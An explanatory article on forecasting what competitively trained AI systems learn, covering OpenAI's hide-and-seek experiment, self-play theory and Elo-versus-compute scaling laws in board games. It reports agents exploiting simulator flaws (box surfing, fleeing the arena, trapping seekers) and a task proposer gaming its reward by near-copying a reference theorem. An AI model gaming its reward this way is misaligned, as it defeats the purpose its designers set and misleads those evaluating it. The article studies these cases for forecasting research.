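# Forecasting and evaluating the capabilities of competitively trained AI systems

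## What are competitively trained systems, and what is there to forecast?

A competitively trained AI system learns by playing against other learning systems, most often copies of itself. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players of Go, poker and several video games, and developers now apply the method to language models. Competitive training is a branch of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent from some point in training.

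In competitive training, an agent learns against opponents that are also learning, so the problem it faces changes during training. In most reinforcement learning, the problem stays the same. A robot learning to walk, for example, faces the same floor throughout training. The simplest competitive case is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 each for a draw). When an agent's opponents are current or past copies of itself, the training is called self-play. A population is the set of agents that train against one another, or that researchers rate against one another. It may consist of successive checkpoints from one network or several networks that learn side by side.

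The designer of such a system specifies the rules of the game and how the winner is decided, and the system learns its strategy through training. That strategy can surprise people who know the game well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of Libratus, a poker program that outplayed champions in 2017 with aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which nobody had asked it to make and which were not then part of top-level play. Reading a system's specification is therefore not enough to predict what it will be able to do.

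### How an opponent becomes a curriculum

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) starts with a solitaire version of Go. A lone player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, produces a game that has occupied people for millennia. Whenever one player changes strategy, the other's best reply changes too, so the other player has to learn again and eventually creates a new problem for the first. Leibo and colleagues call this self-generated sequence of problems an autocurriculum.

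Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. They put a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid into a few simple contests in a physics simulator. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a round ring. The winner receives +1000 and the loser −1000. Both receive −1000 for a draw, so the game is not strictly zero-sum, and stalling is as bad as losing. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to cross to the far side while another tries to stop it and remain standing. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out.

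For roughly the first 10 to 15% of training, the agents also received small rewards at every step for actions such as standing up and moving forward, because a humanoid that cannot stand would never win by chance. These rewards then faded to zero, leaving only those for the contest itself. The agents were never rewarded directly for blocking, ducking or trickery. Yet the blocker in You Shall Not Pass learned to raise a hand in the runner's way, and the runner eventually learned to duck. In one Sumo run, an agent began charging, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. The kicker in the shoot-out darted left and right just before reaching the ball. This is a feint, a visible move that draws the opponent's response away from the real plan.

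Bansal and colleagues tested whether the early step-by-step rewards explained the agents' skill by leaving those rewards on throughout training for some agents. In Sumo, these agents only stood up and moved towards the centre, and they lost by a clear margin to agents whose early rewards had faded out. Some of what the wrestlers learned also carried over to a setting with no opponent. Under a simulated wind, a Sumo agent stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, against 179 for an agent trained only to walk. The gap shrank as the wind grew stronger, to 123 steps against 95 at three times the force.

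The paper briefly notes that different random seeds, meaning different starting points for the same training code, often led to somewhat different behaviour. The same program can produce a humanoid that butts with its head or one that charges, which makes the behaviour harder to forecast.

### Best responses, equilibria and the choice of opponents

Game theory has exact terms for the agents' goals, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain them. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. Suppose a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25 per round. Always playing rock averages 0 and always playing scissors averages −0.25, so paper is the best response.

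It is a poor policy to settle on, since the best response to paper is scissors. The chase stops only when both players choose each move a third of the time at random, because every possible reply then averages zero. That pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing policy alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

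$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i,$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff, $\pi_i^*$ its equilibrium policy and $\pi_{-i}^*$ the equilibrium policies of everyone else. An equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors cannot lose on average, whoever sits opposite. It also cannot win: against the opponent who favours rock it still earns 0, where plain paper would have earned 0.25.

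An agent that trains only against its newest copy may never make lasting progress, because it can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Leibo and colleagues point out that forgetting makes this worse, since old strategies can return once the network no longer knows how to beat them. The usual remedy is to keep earlier versions as opponents. To measure the effect, Bansal and colleagues trained Sumo humanoids under four rules for picking opponents and then matched the results against each other. The humanoid that had trained only against the latest version of its opponent won 25% of its games, while the one whose opponents came from the newer half of the training history won 63%. For the ant, drawing on the whole history worked best, perhaps because even an untrained ant is an obstacle in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over.

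Larger projects choose training opponents in more elaborate ways. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at a simplified version of the video game Dota 2, played its current self 80% of the time and past versions the other 20%. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained among a population that included "main exploiters", agents trained only to beat the main agents. Another family of methods adds policies to the population one at a time. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of these methods, describes how each new policy trains against a mixture of the existing ones, which can make it more robust than training against itself alone.

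None of this gives forecasters a theorem to rely on. Computing a Nash equilibrium is generally intractable in complex games, and Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five succeeded without a formal game-theoretic proof of why they should.

### Where developers use competition now

Competitive training is still used mainly in games. Besides Go, chess and two-player poker, the survey by Zhang and colleagues covers six-player poker, mahjong, and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Training also takes less compute than it used to. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game with hidden information in seven days on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

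Language models are often trained competitively for purposes other than winning the game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had a single model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker and a simple negotiation game. A prompt told the model which role it held, and the outcome of the game was its reward. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea by having a language model write 26 further games, using templates that prevented the generated part from altering the reward code. Both groups wanted to improve general reasoning, so a rating in the game is not the quantity they would most like to predict. Competitive training is also used for security. OpenAI trains GPT-Red, an attacking model, against defender models that earn reward for resisting its attacks and finishing their tasks (SiliconANGLE, July 2026).

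The word "self-play" also covers schemes that are not quite competition, in which a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and a program checks the answers. If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, a common reward for the proposer is $1 - s$, but only when $s$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 (*CompassPlay*, 2026). A task that the solver always fails would be a complete win for the proposer in a zero-sum game, but here it earns nothing or even a penalty. The proposer does best with tasks that the solver can only just manage, so it acts more like a demanding teacher than an opponent. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) models the two roles as having different objectives: the proposer shapes a curriculum and the solver completes tasks.

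Expectations from Go and chess may not carry over to such schemes. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that extensive self-play in zero-sum games should reach superhuman level given enough compute and a large enough model. When one player sets tasks for another, however, it argues that a sufficiently capable task-setter has dominant strategies that teach the solver nothing useful and stop progress. That argument is theoretical, but *CompassPlay* reports a similar problem on a small scale. In one experiment, the proposer was rewarded for theorems whose effect on the solver's training resembled that of a reference theorem, and it had access to the reference. By the 75th iteration, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the reference. A tic-tac-toe player has no such shortcut, because the rules decide who has won. The copying result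 comes from a single run, and a penalty for similarity suppressed the copying.

### Strength, repertoire and the worst case

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, a single number per player, fitted so that differences between ratings predict results. For players A and B with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

For a 200-point lead, the exponent in the formula is −0.5. Since $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316 and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, the stronger player should win about 76% of the time. If draws are possible, the formula gives the expected score instead, with a draw worth half a point.

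*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) explains that Elo is based on an older and simpler model, the Bradley-Terry model. This model gives each player a positive strength $\gamma$ and sets A's expected score against B at $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A + \gamma_B)$. Setting $R = 400 \log_{10} \gamma$ gives the Elo formula, so Elo is Bradley-Terry on a logarithmic scale. A 200-point lead is a strength ratio of about 3.2 to 1, and a 400-point lead is 10 to 1. Multiplying every player's strength by the same factor adds the same constant to every rating and changes no prediction, so an Elo number has no meaning outside the population that produced it.

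The formula can also convert a win record into a rating lead. The Generals.io agent's record of 189 wins to 67 against one opponent gives a lead of about 180 points, and its record of 32 to 18 against the other gives a lead of about 100. The second record covers only 50 games, so the 95% interval for that lead runs from almost zero to about 200 points.

Before a training run starts, someone might want to forecast the system's strength, its repertoire and its worst case. The repertoire is the set of skills and environment exploits the agents will learn, where an environment exploit is a behaviour that gains reward through a flaw or unforeseen possibility in the simulator or the scoring. The worst case is how badly the finished system could lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it, however well it does against all other opponents.

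A system's skills and its competitive results don't always improve together. Leibo and colleagues recount that AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered several of the standard sequences that human experts play and later discarded some of them. A stronger player therefore need not have every skill of a weaker one. A new skill may also have no visible effect on the results, as happened with one late defence in the hide-and-seek experiment in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019).

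A strong system can also do badly against its worst-case opponent. If nearly all rock-paper-scissors players in a group favour rock, one who always plays paper will have the highest rating but lose every round to one who always plays scissors. Bansal and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their wrestlers. After very long training, policies did well against the kind of opponent they knew but generalised poorly to others, such as opponents trained from a different random seed. Having a skill doesn't protect a system against a targeted opponent either. A poker player may have learned to bluff, or represent a hidden hand as stronger or weaker than it is, but do it so often that an attentive opponent profits by calling.

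The three also differ in what forecasters can use to predict them. Strength is a number, so forecasters can plot it against compute for small training runs and extrapolate to larger ones. Someone has to think of a skill before anyone can estimate how likely a system is to learn it, and the worst case depends on an opponent that nobody has trained yet.

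## What did the hide-and-seek experiment produce that its designers did not expect?

The hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues ran at OpenAI is the best-documented case of competing agents learning strategies their designers had not thought of. The agents went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy. The first four did not surprise the researchers, who thought the fourth was the last.

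### The rules and the reward

The game takes place in a physics simulator, on a square floor with randomly placed walls and rooms. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The floor also holds two ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of which are elongated. Each agent is a sphere that can move, grab the nearest object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are unobstructed and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. It also has 30 range sensors around its body that measure the distance to obstacles.

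A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward, which gives the hiders time to run away or move objects around. At each step after that, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The only other reward is a penalty of −10 for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. Agents earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp, so using these objects helps them only by changing who can see whom.

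All the agents share one neural network, but each acts on its own observations. Baker and colleagues also tried giving each agent its own network parameters. Those agents went through the same six stages but needed more games.

### Six stages, and a long wait before the fifth

At first the hiders ran away clumsily and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts during the preparation phase by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. It took the seekers another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. The hiders countered this after only about 10 million more games by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

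Baker and colleagues expected the progression to end at this point, since the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. No new strategy appeared for about 270 million games. Then, at about 380 million games in total, the seekers began bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it across the arena to the fort. The researchers called this box surfing. In response, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their fort. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates this last stage to 458 million games, and puts box surfing slightly later than the paper does, at almost 390 million.

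The gaps between stages were about 25, 75, 10, 270 and 70 to 80 million games. Nobody could have predicted the fourth gap from the first three, and anyone who had stopped the run at 300 million games would have reported only four stages. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team was "definitely surprised" by box surfing. OpenAI wrote in its post about the work that the agents found strategies "some of which we did not know our environment supported".

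Baker and colleagues now think this environment will probably produce no more than six stages, because its space of strategies is bounded. They may well be right, but they made a similar judgement after the fourth stage.

Competition seems to have driven the tool use. The researchers also trained agents that had no opponent and earned reward for reaching situations they had rarely visited before, a method known as intrinsic motivation. When the reward depended only on the positions of the boxes on the floor, the agents moved boxes a lot, but without much apparent direction. When it depended on everything a hide-and-seek agent can observe, they moved boxes far less. Intrinsic motivation therefore relied on a person deciding in advance that boxes mattered, whereas in hide-and-seek, competing against opponents gave the agents a reason to use them.

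### Why an agent could surf a box

Box surfing depends on how the simulator handles grabbing and moving. When an agent grabs a box, the simulator rigidly fastens the two together in their current relative position. The agent has to be close to the box, and it can grab a box that it is standing on. The move action applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. So if an agent grabs the box beneath it and moves, the box moves too.

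A person standing on a crate could not do this. Any force that pushes the person forward off the crate pushes the crate backward just as hard. Gripping the crate doesn't help, because the forces between the person and the crate cancel out for the pair. The simulated agent can do it because the force that moves it does not push back on anything.

In the full manoeuvre, the seeker drags a box that the hiders have left unlocked next to a locked ramp, which can't be moved but can still be climbed. The seeker needs the ramp because the boxes are too tall to climb without one. From the top of the ramp it gets onto the box, grabs it and pushes itself towards the fort, where it jumps in. The height also helps on the way, because the seeker can look over walls and only needs to see a hider to earn its reward.

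The environment's designers did not expect this because the rules for grabbing, moving and locking are each sensible on their own and cause trouble only in combination. Someone reading the code could have foreseen it, since all the necessary rules were there. Anyone who thought to ask what happens when an agent grabs the box under its feet could have tried it by hand.

Knowing that surfing was possible would also not have been enough to predict that agents would do it. While the ramps could be moved, a seeker could take one to the fort. Surfing became worth learning only once the hiders started locking the ramps far away but left some boxes loose. A forecaster would have had to predict ramp defence first and then ask what a seeker could still do with a fixed ramp and a loose box. The team found ramp defence unsurprising, but they missed the fairly specific question that followed from it,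 which is much easier to identify in hindsight.

Baker and colleagues count box surfing as the fifth of six emergent strategies in their results, but in their discussion they list it among the ways in which agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". It can fairly be called both a skill and an exploit. But the sixth stage exists only as a defence against the fifth, so both stages depend on the simulator letting agents move without touching the ground. If the move action had required contact with the ground, the progression might have stopped at four stages, as the designers expected.

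### Other exploits, and a trap for the seekers

Some of the other exploits were cruder. Hiders ran out of the arena while shielding themselves with boxes, and agents took advantage of inaccuracies in the simulated physics. According to OpenAI's post, agents quite often find an unintended way to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

In a variant described in the paper's appendix, Baker and colleagues had three hiders protect 50 food pellets from two seekers. The seekers earned +3 for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. The hiders had seven elongated boxes and 100 time steps to prepare while the seekers could not move. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

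After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders had learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes. The seekers could not act during this phase, but other agents could still push them around. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance and then fetched a box, keeping out of the others' way as they left. Baker and colleagues write that this behaviour was "completely surprising to us".

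They then varied a penalty that the hiders received for being close to the outer walls. Originally, it applied only after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the hiders learned the trap with half as much training as in the original version, and one of them stayed inside with the seekers. With the penalty throughout the game, the trap took twice as much training as in the original, and the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance. Penalising one part of the behaviour delayed it and changed its details, but the seekers ended up in the corner in every version.

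### How scale and design changed the outcome

Whether the later stages appeared depended on settings that have little to do with the game's rules, such as the batch size, which is the amount of experience used for each update to the network. The default batch was 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive time steps. With this setting and a network of 1.6 million parameters, the agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, in 34 hours. The game counts for the individual stages add up to about 110 million, so these figures are probably approximate. At the same pace, 380 million games would take about four days.

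Cutting the batch size to 32,000 made training slower but hardly changed the number of games the agents needed. The paper reports that runs at 16,000 and 8,000 "never converged". OpenAI's post says only that they did not reach ramp defence in the allotted number of episodes, so longer training might have got them there. Either way, this is a problem for anyone forecasting a large run from small ones, because a researcher who had tried only the two smaller settings would have seen no sign of the fourth or fifth stage.

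The agents' progress also depended on what a second network could see during training. This network estimates how much reward is still to come, and the agents learn by comparing what happened with that estimate. By default, it sees the whole arena, including whatever is hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues limited it to the agent's own view, agents trained with the same compute never got past ramp use, even though the rules, the reward and what the agents could see during play were unchanged.

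The researchers also varied how much the arena changed from one game to the next:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
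| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that less randomisation leads to fewer stages. The table supports this overall, but walls account for much of the difference. With random walls, the agents reached all six stages even when each team had one member and the boxes never varied in number or shape, whereas without walls they never got beyond four. Removing the walls makes the arena less varied, but it also takes away something to build a fort against, and these runs cannot separate the two effects. In two of the settings without walls, the hiders built no forts and instead ran around using boxes as movable shields.

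In a variant with moving food, a small design change led the hiders to adopt a different strategy. They earned extra reward for eating a pellet while hidden, and each time they ate it, another appeared somewhere in a central square. To eat safely, they needed a fort that covered the whole square. When the square's sides were one sixth of the arena's width, they learned to build one after about 15 billion samples. At one fifth, it took 45 billion. At one quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Someone who had seen only the first two results might have predicted a longer training time rather than a change in strategy.

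Other changes altered the agents' methods but kept the general pattern of play. In a simpler arena with one fixed room, the agents could lock boxes but not ramps, so the hiders dragged the ramp into the room before blocking the doors with boxes. The game still went through four stages, from chasing to ramp defence.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) partially replicated the experiment outside OpenAI in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. Their agents could fly, so they left out ramps and gave the hiders windows and doorways to block. The hiders learned to run away and then to barricade themselves in, which corresponds to the first two stages of the original experiment. However, they received a reward for closing each door or window, so the barricades were partly specified in advance. The hiders also trained on four levels of increasing difficulty.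 Without these levels, they had learned only to run away after 3.3 million steps.

Kamal and colleagues report that the hiders in their replication learned to build shelters in 2.3 million steps. They compare this with 25 million in the original experiment, but that figure counts whole games, which at 240 steps each come to 6 billion steps. The replication provides no evidence about box surfing, because its flying agents had no ramps to lock or climb.

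### What the reward curve and the movement statistics showed

It might seem that a new strategy would at least show up in the reward. In this game it often need not. Let $p$ be the share of time steps after the preparation phase in which all the hiders are out of sight. Leaving aside the penalty for leaving the arena, the average reward per step is

$$\bar r_{\text{hiders}} = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1, \qquad \bar r_{\text{seekers}} = 1 - 2p.$$

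The two curves are mirror images, so together they measure only how often the hiders are hidden ($p$). If $p$ is one half, both teams average zero, which could happen with beginners who stumble into each other half the time or with expert hiders whose forts expert seekers breach half the time. If both teams improve at the same rate, the curve stays flat, just as it would if neither were learning.

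The reward curve can even fall while agents are learning something new. The hiders' reward was still falling after they discovered how to defend against box surfing. Baker and colleagues suggest that this was because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. An Elo rating helps in part, since it can show that today's agents beat last week's, but it does not show whether they win through a new strategy or by doing an old one better.

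The researchers recorded the largest distance that any box or ramp moved and how many objects of each type were locked, both in the preparation phase and in the game as a whole. Several stages of the agents' learning are visible in these measurements. When the hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked more boxes during preparation. When the seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more during the main phase. When the hiders learned to defend against surfing, they locked more boxes during preparation. There was also some division of labour, as teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

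Box surfing, the strategy that surprised everyone, was the least visible in the statistics. It only slightly increased how far boxes moved during the main phase. A seeker dragging a box along the floor would produce the same kind of increase, because the statistic measures how far a box moved, but not its direction or whether anyone was standing on it. A count of the time steps that seekers spent on top of moving boxes would have revealed surfing at once, but nobody would think to collect it without already having the idea of surfing.

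In practice, the statistics helped show when agents developed strategies that people could recognise by watching the games. Baker and colleagues expect watching to become intractable as environments grow, and good statistics of this kind to become difficult and costly to design, so they also tried testing their agents on separate tasks outside the game.

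## Can playing strength be predicted from compute?

Playing strength is easier to forecast than the strategies in hide-and-seek, because researchers can measure it as a single number and plot it against the size of a training run. In several board games, the Elo rating of the best agents rises by about the same amount each time the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) grows tenfold. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. Where a scaling law holds, they can use a series of small training runs to forecast the result of a large one.

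### Hex on boards of seven sizes

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found the first scaling law for self-play, using the game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex works on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder without changing its rules by enlarging the board from 3×3 up to 9×9.

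The agents learned with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method for board games. A neural network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them by looking ahead, and the network learns from the resulting games against itself. Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 checkpoints. Each pair of agents played 1,024 games. Training and rating together took about 600 hours on consumer graphics cards.

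Elo ratings only measure differences between players, so Jones set the zero point at the rating of MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Weaker players have negative ratings.

Each training run followed an S-shaped curve, from random play up to a plateau. For every amount of compute, Jones took the highest rating that any agent had reached, which gives a "compute frontier". The frontiers had the same shape on every board: flat at first, then a straight incline, then flat again at perfect play. With $C$ for compute and $b$ for the length of the board's side, the fit for the incline is

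$$\text{Elo} \approx 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400.$$

A tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo. Perfect play corresponds to an Elo of zero, so the compute $C$ it requires on a board of width $b$ is given by $\log_{10} C = (430\,b + 4400)/510$. Increasing the width by one cell raises $\log_{10} C$ by 430/510, or about 0.84, which means perfect play takes about seven times as much compute. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes more than 100,000 times as much.

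Two other figures in the paper are less reliable. Jones writes that each step in board size adds 500 Elo to the gap between random and perfect play and quadruples the compute needed for any improvement over random play. The fitted parameters give about 270 Elo and a factor of two. The 270 Elo figure is also more consistent with the 2,000 Elo gap that Jones reports for the 9×9 board.

At a slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, doubling the compute adds $500 \times \log_{10} 2$, or about 150 Elo. The Elo formula converts a 150-point advantage into an expected win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-150/400})$, or about 70%. An agent with twice its opponent's compute should therefore win about 70% of the time, which Jones rounds to two in three.

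Jones notes that a toy model behaves in much the same way. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one side draws $n$ numbers and the other $m$, each of the $n + m$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first side wins with probability $n/(n+m)$. A side with twice as many draws as its opponent therefore wins exactly two thirds of the time. Jones suggests that each Hex agent may have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that whichever agent picks the better strategy wins. Jones treats the similarity as a coincidence until other games show it too, and it is only approximate. A tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo in the toy model and 500 in Hex, so a player with ten times the compute wins 91% of the time in the model and about 95% in Hex.

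Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Slow Down* that this figure of 400 holds for any process that makes independent attempts and keeps the best, provided that the scores come from a continuous distribution. They use it as a yardstick for language-model agents working on open-ended programming and research problems. These agents were not competing in training, and the compute measured is what they use while working on a problem. Several of them at first gained more than 400 Elo per tenfold increase in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than that in the combined results, which shows that the slope of a scaling curve can change even while a system keeps improving. At those budgets, starting afresh several times would have worked better than carrying on.

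Jones's most useful finding for forecasting is that performance on small versions of a game, which take less compute, predicted performance on larger versions. Jones fitted the curve to the smaller boards only and compared its predictions with the frontiers on the larger ones. The error started small and shrank roughly exponentially as Jones included more small boards in the fit. However, Jones made these predictions in hindsight, having already trained agents on all the boards and tried several kinds of curve before choosing one.

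### A shallower slope in Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros looked for the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five tokens and end each turn by rotating one quarter of the board. A player has at most 7 moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents with networks of different widths and repeated each training run with six random seeds.

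Elo is the logarithm of Bradley-Terry strength $\gamma$, so a straight line in Elo means that strength grows as a power of compute. For two agents A and B whose networks are the best size for their budgets,

$$\gamma \propto C^{\alpha_C}, \qquad \text{expected score of A} = \frac{1}{1 + (C_B/C_A)^{\alpha_C}}.$$

The exponent $\alpha_C$ was 0.55 in both games, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 220 Elo (400 × 0.55). A player with twice its opponent's compute has an expected score of 59%. The equivalent exponent for Hex is about 1.3, and Neumann and Gros do not know why it is so much higher. The difference may come from the game itself, or from Jones varying the depth of the networks as well as their width. A forecast that applied the Hex slope to Connect Four would have overestimated the Elo gain from extra compute by a factor of more than two.

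With long enough training, strength also grew as a power of network size, with exponents of 0.88 and 0.87. The best network size for a compute budget $C$ grows roughly as $C^{0.62}$, where the exponent is the compute exponent divided by the size exponent. With ten times the compute, the network should be about four times as large, and training should stop well before the network has learned all it can. If the same rule applied to Go and chess, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them. Neumann and Gros make this comparison cautiously, because those games are much larger and those networks had a different design.

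The line flattens when agents approach perfect play. Neumann and Gros checked this in Connect Four by comparing their agents with a solver, a program that always finds the best move. The largest agents were within 10 Elo of it. For Pentago, they built a nearly perfect opponent by giving their best agent ten times the usual search and a four-terabyte database of optimal opening moves. Without such an opponent for comparison, a forecaster cannot tell whether a curve has flattened because the agents have mastered the game or because training has stopped working.

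Agents that all learn in the same way might share blind spots, and their ratings would then reflect only how well they play against each other. To test for this, Neumann and Gros made weaker versions of the solver by adding randomness to its moves, and rated the Connect Four agents again using only games that involved a solver. The exponent for network size was almost the same.

A network's accuracy in evaluating positions was a much poorer predictor of its playing strength. Neumann and Gros generated Connect Four positions by random play, had the solver label them, and measured each network's error. As network size increased, the error in predicting the winner fell and then rose, while playing strength kept improving. In a later study, larger networks judged positions more accurately when the positions came from the agents' own games. The choice of test positions may explain the difference,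 because strong players rarely reach the positions that random moves produce.

### Common positions, and larger networks that play worse

That later study, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), looks for the cause of the scaling laws in how often each board position occurs. The frequency of the $n$-th most common position is roughly proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1.0. This is Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies. When $\alpha$ is 1, the tenth most common position occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. The pattern arises mostly because games branch, and it appears even when moves are random. Every game passes through the same few opening positions, while later positions are spread over an enormous number of possibilities.

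The link to scaling comes from a theory about language models, in which a network learns separate small tasks in order of frequency and each takes up a fixed amount of capacity. A larger network learns more tasks, but the additional ones are rarer, so each improves performance less. The AlphaZero agents partly fit this pattern. They evaluated the most common positions most accurately, even though these come early in the game and take a solver the longest to work out.

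To test the link, Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the agents chose moves. This changed both the distribution of positions and the scaling exponent, even in the range where move quality stayed the same. The result is decent evidence that the distribution affects the exponent, but it does not yet let anyone calculate the exponent in advance. In the original theory, the error falls as a power $\alpha - 1$ of network size, which would mean no improvement for an $\alpha$ of 1 or less. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that they have no full model connecting positions to Elo.

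The same study found that the law did not hold in checkers or in Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from pits. In both games, ratings rose steadily with network size and then fell for the largest networks. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings scored higher.

Both games remove pieces during play, so the same few nearly empty positions occur at the end of many games. The larger Oware networks evaluated these endings more accurately than the smaller ones did, but evaluated openings less accurately. During training, the largest network first improved on early positions and then got worse at them. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network can lose what it learned about openings because their value keeps changing as the agents improve, while the value of a nearly finished game stays the same. That loss matters because a tree search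 can solve most endings without the network, but not openings.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. The evidence for checkers is weaker, and Neumann and Gros say that leaving out the late positions would not simply solve the problem. In their earlier paper, they suspected the format of Oware's input instead. Whatever the cause, a line fitted to the small and medium networks would have predicted further gains where the ratings fell.

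### Forecasts checked on larger runs

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, criticise earlier work for not checking its scaling laws on larger runs. Jones had done so across board sizes, but not by extrapolating from small compute budgets to large ones. Zheng and colleagues tested that extrapolation in single-agent reinforcement learning, where there is no opponent, using Starpilot and Craftax, two video games with procedurally generated levels.

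Agents can be given Elo ratings without playing each other. In one study, every agent played the same set of 1,024 levels, and for each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level counted as its winner. For each tenfold increase in compute, ratings rose by 241 Elo in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Game scores were much harder to extrapolate because rewards do not increase evenly as agents learn.

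Zheng and colleagues fitted the lines to budgets between $10^{15}$ and $10^{17}$ operations. At ten times the largest budget, the forecast was too high in one game and too low in the other, by 41 to 45 Elo, or about 6 percentage points of win rate. At a hundred times, both forecasts were about 80 Elo too high, so an agent as strong as the forecast would have beaten the real one 61% of the time instead of 50%.

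That is a good result for a hundredfold extrapolation, but there are signs that the trend was flattening. Between the last two budgets, agents with the recommended network size gained about 210 Elo in Starpilot and only 123 in Craftax, where the law predicted 224. Predictions for another tenfold increase in compute might be less accurate.

Converted to the same units, the slopes compare as follows:

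| Setting | Source | Elo per tenfold compute | Expected score with 2× compute | Expected score with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | about 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Best of several independent attempts | Liu and colleagues | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| Starpilot (no opponent) | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax (no opponent) | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 60% | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 59% | 78% |
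| Oware (training incomplete) | Neumann and Gros | about 150 | 56% | 70% |

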